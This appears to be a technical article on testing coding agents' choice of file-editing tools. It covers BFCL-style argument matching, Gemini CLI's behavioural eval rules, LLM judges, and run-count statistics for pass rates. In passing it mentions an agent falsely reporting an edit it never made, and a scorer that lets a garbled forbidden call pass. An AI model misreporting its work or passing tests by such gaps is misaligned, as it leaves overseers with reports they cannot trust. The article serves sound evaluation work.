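Because the effect of code matters more than its exact characters, the script compares the agent's new setting with the expected one as syntax trees. It accepts both `TIMEOUT=60` and `TIMEOUT = 60  # seconds`, but would still reject `TIMEOUT = 60.0`, which works just as well as a timeout. The tester can fix this by listing several accepted answers for the line. If programmers could write a repair in many ways, listing them all is impractical, so the script should run the project's unit tests instead and still check that unrelated lines stay the same.

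### The Berkeley leaderboard's rules

The best-known precedent for checking tool calls with code is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that it compares calls as syntax trees, a method that scales to thousands of functions. The current version is V4, dated 17 July 2025 in G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code and notes. The page for the project's software package, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists no later version in its release of 23 March 2026.

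In one test item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial copy of the benchmark, a user says that a die has a 60% chance of landing on six and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function for this calculation, and the right call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

According to the *bfcl guide*, an independent description of the benchmark, the checker applies these rules:

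- The function name must match, although an underscore may replace a dot because some companies' systems rename functions that way.
- Every required argument must be present, and an argument that isn't in the schema fails the call.
- Types must match, with a few exceptions such as a whole number where the schema asks for a decimal.
- Text values must match apart from whitespace and common punctuation.

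*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes a similar checker that requires lists to be in the right order and fails a whole set of calls if one is wrong.

Most of this suits file tools, and the last rule would fix the first weakness in Zed's tests. But the rule for text values doesn't suit them, because it ignores punctuation. That is sensible for the name of a city, but it could make `6.0` equal to `60` in code and `src/client.py` equal to `src_client.py` in a path.

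Pi rejects calls with invented fields, while Claude Code silently drops the fields, so the same call can fail in one product and work in the other. Running the call shows whether the harness in use accepts it.

A tester who borrows the checker should first try it on correct calls. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to route requests between models, found that the checker stops with an error at any argument that is an object and marks the answer wrong regardless of its content. The benchmark also stores each correct value as a list of accepted answers, so the checker can't distinguish a list of lists from a list of alternatives. Zed's `edits` argument is a list of objects, so it could cause either problem.

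BFCL also has items where the right response is to make no call. They are a precedent for tests that forbid a tool, but they also show how a model can pass such tests for the wrong reason. The version of the older V3 scorer that Llama Stack's *feat* added to Meta's open-source toolkit counts an answer it can't parse as no call, so a model that tries to make a forbidden call and garbles it passes.

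### Google's rules for tests of behaviour

Google has published rules for this kind of test in Gemini CLI, its terminal coding agent. The *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* tells contributors to check which tools the agent called and with what arguments, and never to check the wording of its reply. The wording varies from run to run, so a test that looks for a particular phrase will fail at random. Such a test can also pass when it shouldn't, because an agent can report a successful edit that never happened.

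The guide also forbids restricting the agent's tools in a test. Offering only write and edit tools would make every answer easy to score, but the test would miss agents that would otherwise use the shell.

Every test must also contain at least one positive assertion, meaning a check that the agent called some tool. If the 400-line test checked only that no write call occurred, an agent that apologised and stopped would pass. A program enforces this rule by scanning the test's source code, and it also checks that the named tools exist and that any test involving files seeds them. The scan can't determine whether the assertion is the right one. For example, a test that requires a read and forbids a write satisfies the rule, but an agent that reads `client.py` and never changes it would still pass.

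In their September 2026 article, Mullen and Gunderman recommend a strict check on a single step when a task is simple and has one best solution. In a more complex task, the model may take an unexpected but entirely correct path, so they advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tools and suggest judging the outcome instead, for example with a language model.

The two-line fix is clearly a simple task in this sense, but the check in the article's sample code is too loose for it. The code gives an agent a question about the weather and checks that a web search appears somewhere among its tool calls. This works for a search because other calls alongside it do no harm. The same check for `edit` would pass an agent that made the edit and then overwrote the file.

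### Scoring only the file, or using a judge

Anthropic goes further than Google and says it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Tests that check for specific tool calls in a specific order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't think of. Still, Anthropic has built tests of tool choice for its browser agent. Reading a page's text and taking a screenshot have different drawbacks, so the tests check whether the agent picks the right tool for each situation.

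For file tools, the choice of what to score follows from whether the task has one right tool:

| Task | What to score |
|---|---|
| Small fix in a long file, new file, or requested overwrite | The call and the final file |
| Short file, or many scattered changes | The final file only |
| Bug that programmers could fix in several ways | The unit tests, the size of the change and the unrelated lines |
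| Vague request, or a change to written text | A judge's verdict on the final file, with code to check what it can |

A test that scores only the final file should let the agent finish the task instead of stopping after one response. It also has to compare every file in the project, since the agent can get `client.py` right and still delete something elsewhere. The record of calls is still useful for counting passes and tokens, even when no particular call is wrong.

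Strict checks on the result can be unfair too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific results, partly because the scorer expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed several such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. When every run of a test fails, the cause is more likely to be a fault in the test than a model that can never do the task.

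A language model judge is useful when the right answer can take many forms. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) uses one to compare arguments because "Connaught Place" and "CP, Delhi" are the same place, and no simple rule would match them. For a coding agent, a request to clarify a paragraph in a project's documentation or clean up a Makefile also has many right answers. Code can check that the old `make` targets are still there, but not whether the result is clearer.

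Some evaluations use a language model as a judge where code would be enough. *UniACE* (2026) instructs a language model to apply BFCL's matching rules, including case-sensitive matching of function names. This gives up the main advantage of those rules, which *Notation Matters* (2026) describes as avoiding the cost and variance of a judge. Code can check a path or count changed lines, so neither task needs a judge.

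When a judge is necessary, Anthropic advises comparing its verdicts with those of human experts and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Anthropic also recommends using a separate judge for each question. For the Makefile, one judge could decide whether the new text is clearer and another whether the commit message describes the change accurately, while code counts the missing targets.

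## How many runs a test needs and how to read them

A model samples its responses, so the same decision point can produce a small edit in one run and a whole-file write in the next. An agent that overwrites `client.py` half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single run. The tester wants to know the agent's error rate, which is the fraction of wrong choices it would make over unlimited runs. A limited number of runs can only narrow it to a range.

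### What a clean result proves

If an agent errs with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, it passes n runs in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Zed runs each of the two `write_file` tests by Fenner and Brandt 100 times and requires every run to pass. An agent that fails 1% of runs has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing such a test.

The same formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean result. By convention, a rate is implausible if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for 30 runs or more. After 100 clean runs, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. A single error in 100 runs raises the limit to 4.7%, and five errors raise it to 10.2%.

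Gemini CLI asks contributors to run a new test at least three times locally. Three runs will miss an error that occurs 10% of the time about 73% of the time, and a tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Three runs are enough to weed out tests that fail very often, since a test that fails half the time passes all three runs only one time in eight.

The table shows how often an agent passes under four rules, depending on its true error rate:

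| Rule | 1% errors | 2% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 runs pass | 97% | 94% | 86% | 73% |
| At least 95 of 100 pass | Over 99% | 98% | 62% | 6% |
| At least 99 of 100 pass | 74% | 40% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 of 100 pass | 37% | 13% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 100% to 99% lets many more good agents pass, but an agent that errs 2% of the time also passes 40% of the time. To choose a rule, a tester should decide which error rate is acceptable and which is not. If 1% is acceptable and 5% is not, 200 runs with up to four errors allowed work well. An agent with a 1% error rate passes 95% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate passes 3% of the time. No rule in the table separates these two agents as well.

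### Zed's thresholds and pass rates in 2025

Zed used looser thresholds for some of its older tests. One of its test files, *evals.rs*, also records how several models did between May and July 2025. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the figures are useful only as an example of how much models can differ.

| Task | Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
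|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move code into a new method | 95% | 99% | 97% | 98% | 11% | 100% |
| Delete one function | 95% | 100% | 96% | 100% | – | – |
| Switch to another compiler kit | 95% | 96% | 11% | 99% | – | – |
| Add a constructor and tests | 95% | 88% | 99% | 98% | – | – |
| Translate comments into Italian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Comment out certain lines | 51% | 59% | 81% | 95% | 78% | 0% |

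The translation test runs 200 times and the others run 100 times. In each of these tests, the prewritten conversation ends with a call to the edit tool in edit mode. The scores therefore measure how well each model wrote the edit, not whether it would have chosen that tool.

The gap between 97% and 99% in the first row could easily be chance, but Claude Sonnet 4's 11% is too far below its predecessor's 96% on the same task for chance to explain. A team that switches to a newer model from the same company therefore has to repeat its tests.

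A 51% threshold checks only that the agent is right more often than wrong. If a model's true pass rate on the last task fell from 95% to 60%, the model would still meet that threshold 97% of the time.

### Gemini CLI's labels and nightly runs

Gemini CLI labels each behavioural test `ALWAYS_PASSES`, `USUALLY_PASSES` or `USUALLY_FAILS` instead of using a numerical threshold. The label determines whether the test runs in continuous integration (CI), the automatic checks that a project runs on each proposed code change. Gunderman, under his GitHub name gundermanc (2026), explained in *ci(evals): only run evals in CI if prompts or tools changed* that CI runs only the `ALWAYS_PASSES` tests. A change that breaks a `USUALLY_PASSES` test can therefore still go through.

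A test has to be very reliable before it can block other people's work. If CI runs 50 tests once each, and the agent fails each one 1% of the time, about 39% of changes will have at least one failure that they did not cause.

New tests therefore start as `USUALLY_PASSES`, and contributors promote them to `ALWAYS_PASSES` once nightly results show they are stable. Gemini CLI's guide does not specify how many clean nights are required. Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evals*, instructions for agents that work on these tests, refers to a separate file for the promotion thresholds.

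Developers can also demote tests. In February 2026, NTaylorMullen demoted one because the agent's behaviour varied too much between runs (*chore(evals): update validation_fidelity_pre_existing_errors to USUALLY_PASSES*, 2026). Another developer, jerop, did the same with every test of the tool that saves memories. The project still tracks these tests, but a real decline in one of them no longer blocks a change.

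The nightly runs add repetitions and more models. When *fix(evals): remove tool restrictions and add compile-time guards* (SandyTao520, 2026) changed three test files, the nightly workflow ran each file three times on each of six models, and all 54 jobs passed. This is good evidence that the change broke nothing badly on any of the models, but weak evidence about any single model, because an error rate of up to 63% is still possible after three clean runs. At three runs a night, ten clean nights would lower that limit to about 10%, and collecting 100 runs would take 34 nights. Combining nights makes sense only if the model, the prompt and the tools stay the same.

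The nightly summary table also shows an overall pass rate for the current run and earlier ones, which gundermanc added in *feat(evals): add overall pass rate row to eval nightly summary table* to make regressions easier to spot. This rate can hide a serious failure, because in a suite of 50 tests, one test that drops from 100% to zero lowers it by only two percentage points.

Google's developers have tried to limit how much these tests slow down other work. In March 2026, failing tests blocked CI. gundermanc removed the block, found that a real regression had caused the failures, and fixed it. He then made the tests compulsory again, but only for changes to the prompts, the tools or the tests themselves. In April, *Alisa/approve button* (alisa-alisa, 2026) made test runs on proposed changes require a maintainer's approval because they are expensive. By September, Mullen and Gunderman were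 advising teams to track pass rates over larger batches instead of blocking changes on single runs.

The March failure is a reason not to dismiss every failed test as noise. A sensible compromise is to let a single failure trigger 100 more runs, and to block the change only if the pass rate in those runs is below the threshold.

### Comparing two prompts

Telling two prompts apart takes more runs than checking one. Suppose the agent errs 10% of the time with the old prompt and 5% with the new one. In 100 runs of each, the tester would expect ten errors with the old prompt and five with the new one, but chance alone often produces a gap that large. A standard statistical test would detect the improvement only about a quarter of the time.

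The number of runs needed for each prompt is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms, in either direction, to 5% of tests in which the prompts are equally good. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 435 runs per prompt, or 870 in total.

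The difference between the rates matters most because the formula divides by its square. The first and last rows below use the invented results from the test of where to put a rule about file tools:

| Error rates | Runs for each prompt |
|---|---|
| 12% and 4% | About 180 |
| 10% and 5% | About 435 |
| 4% and 3% | About 5,300 |

A test of one decision is cheap enough to make the middle row practical. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, a run that sends 20,000 tokens costs ten cents, so the middle row's 870 runs cost $87, not counting output. Confirming a one-point improvement, as in the last row, would cost more than $1,000, which few builders would find worthwhile.

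The calculation assumes one planned comparison. A team that compares 50 tests every night at the 5% level will see two or three false alarms a night even if nothing has changed. Before acting on an alarm, the team should repeat that test with fresh runs.

### More cases instead of more runs

Running one case 435 times shows how the agent behaves in that case, but not how often it chooses the wrong tool in general, because other cases may have longer files, vaguer requests or a previous edit that failed.

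Suppose the agent errs half the time in one of ten kinds of situation and never in the others. Its average error rate is 5%. A tester who picks one case at random has a 90% chance of picking a kind where the agent never errs. A thousand runs of that case would all pass, which would seem to put the error rate below 0.3%.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For m randomly chosen cases with n runs each, it is

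√(B/m + W/(mn))

B is the variance of the error rate between cases, and W is the average of p(1 − p) within a case. In this example, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. The same 200 runs then give very different precision:

| Cases | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1.5 points |

More runs reduce only the second term, so with a single case the error never falls below 15 points. For a general estimate, the tester should add cases before adding runs. Repeating one case is still the right way to check whether a known fault has come back, because that question concerns only that case.

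Several checks within one run don't count as extra runs. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* gives an example of a response that passes four of five checks and fails the check for customer data in the logs. Its pass rate is zero, and the four passes don't show how often the agent would leak the data.

### Running the same cases under both prompts

Testing two prompts on the same cases, rather than on different ones, prevents an easier set from making the worse prompt look better. In the example with 20 cases and ten runs of each, this reduces the standard error of the difference between the prompts from 5.0 points to 1.6, provided that the better prompt helps about equally in every case.

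GitKraken, which makes software for working with Git, publishes benchmark results that can be compared task by task. The benchmark gives a model 204 Git tasks and asks for the answers once as plain text and once in a fixed JSON format. GitKraken's *Google / gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview* reports that the model passed 196 tasks with text and 185 with JSON. It passed 184 tasks in both formats and failed seven in both, so the results differed on only 13 tasks. The model passed 12 of those only with text and one only with JSON.

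If the formats were equally good, each of the 13 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to one would occur about 0.3% of the time. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated raises that figure to about 3%, which is much weaker evidence of a difference. Even the 0.3% figure is somewhat too low because similar tasks tend to fail together, and the pass rate fell by 25 points in each of three categories, including rebasing.

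GitKraken's *Google / gemini-3.6-flash* reports a difference that could easily be chance. JSON again scored lower, with 194 passes against 197, but the two formats had different results on just nine tasks, of which JSON failed six and passed three. Two equally good formats would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

Running each case once with each prompt saves more runs the more the failures overlap. If every case that fails under the new prompt also fails under the old one, about 160 cases are enough to tell a 10% failure rate from a 5% one. If the failures are unrelated, pairing the runs this way saves nothing, and the tester still needs about 435 cases.

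### When a pass rate falls

A drop from 99 passes in 100 to 95 would happen by chance about one time in five, counting equal moves in either direction. The tester should therefore start with another batch of runs and count all of them. Rerunning a failed test until it passes hides the problem, since an agent that errs half the time passes at least one of three attempts 87.5% of the time. If the drop remains, these steps narrow down the cause:

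1. Read the failed calls and sort them by type.
2. Separate service errors from wrong choices.
3. Check the test itself.
4. Change the order of the tools.
5. Repeat the test on the previous model.

The first step separates wrong tool choices from faulty edits, and it can also expose a fault outside the model. For example, ten paths that all lack the same folder name suggest a fault in the test or the harness.

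The second step can change the pass rate. Suppose 100 runs produce 92 passes, two wrong choices and six lost connections. The pass rate is 92% if the lost connections count as failures and 97.9% if they are excluded. Solace's *Reading Results*, the manual for a platform that runs agents, calls such runs missing measurements and advises users to exclude them before comparing pass rates.

That advice is sound for a refused login or an overloaded server, but timeouts need more care. A whole-file write takes much longer to generate than an edit, so a time limit will cut off more wrong choices than right ones. Excluding timeouts would make the agent look better than it is. *Add some dos and don'ts to behavioral evals README* (gundermanc, 2026) added advice on failing tests and also raised Google's time limit to three minutes. A tester should report timeouts separately and repeat those runs with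 a longer limit.

Zed's 2025 results show why the third step matters. In one task, the user asked the model to comment out every line that interacts with a component called `BlinkManager`, but the prewritten tool call described the edit as commenting out one call to it. GPT-4.1 passed none of its runs. According to a note in *evals.rs*, the model followed the tool call's description too literally. The failures therefore reflect a contradiction in the test at least as much as a weakness in the model.

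According to another note in the file, the result for the constructor task depends heavily on a harness setting, the tolerance for wrong line numbers. A higher tolerance raises the pass rate but can put new code in the wrong place, and the test may still pass. Changing such a setting could therefore change the pass rate even if the model's output stayed the same. Rescoring the reference answer and the known wrong calls is a quick way to find many faults of this kind.

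The fourth step checks whether the agent's choice depends on the order in which the tools are listed, since order strongly affects some models. If the pass rate is 99% with the edit tool first and 80% with it second, an otherwise harmless change, such as adding a new tool, may have caused the drop. Clearer tool descriptions are then a better fix than restoring the old order, because the next new tool could cause the same problem.

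The last step is to run the test on the previous model with the current prompt and tools. If the previous model still passes, the new model is the likely cause. If it now fails too, the tester should look at recent changes to the prompt, the tools and the harness. This works only if the tester can still call the exact earlier version. *Eval Suite*, the manual for another set of agent tests, ties each saved baseline to a specific model ID. It also requires a person to inspect a clean run before it becomes the baseline, which keeps testers from accepting a gradual decline as the new baseline.

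### What single decisions leave untested

A high pass rate on single decisions is weak evidence that an agent will get through a long session without a mistake, because small error rates add up over many changes. If an agent makes the wrong choice 1% of the time and changes existing files 50 times in a session, it has a 39% chance of at least one wrong choice. An agent that passes 100 runs without an error could still have an error rate of 3%, which would raise that chance to 78%.

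Those figures hold if each decision is independent and no harder than the one in the test. Agents often do worse in real sessions, because failed edits and outdated copies of files build up in the conversation. A test that starts with a fresh request would have missed the malformed edits that Ronacher found when Claude Opus 4.8 continued a long session.

Decision points taken from late in real sessions cover part of this gap, but they still test only the next response, so they don't show whether the agent recovers from a mistake or repeats it. To find that out, the tester has to run some sessions to the end and compare the whole project with what the user asked for. Mullen and Gunderman likewise recommend using tests of single behaviours alongside end-to-end benchmarks.

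Full sessions cost more to run, so a team will run fewer of them, and the same limits apply. After twenty clean sessions, the true share of sessions with a wrong overwrite could still be as high as 14%. Logs of daily use contain far more sessions than a team could stage, and tracking whole-file replacements in them can reveal errors in situations nobody thought to test.
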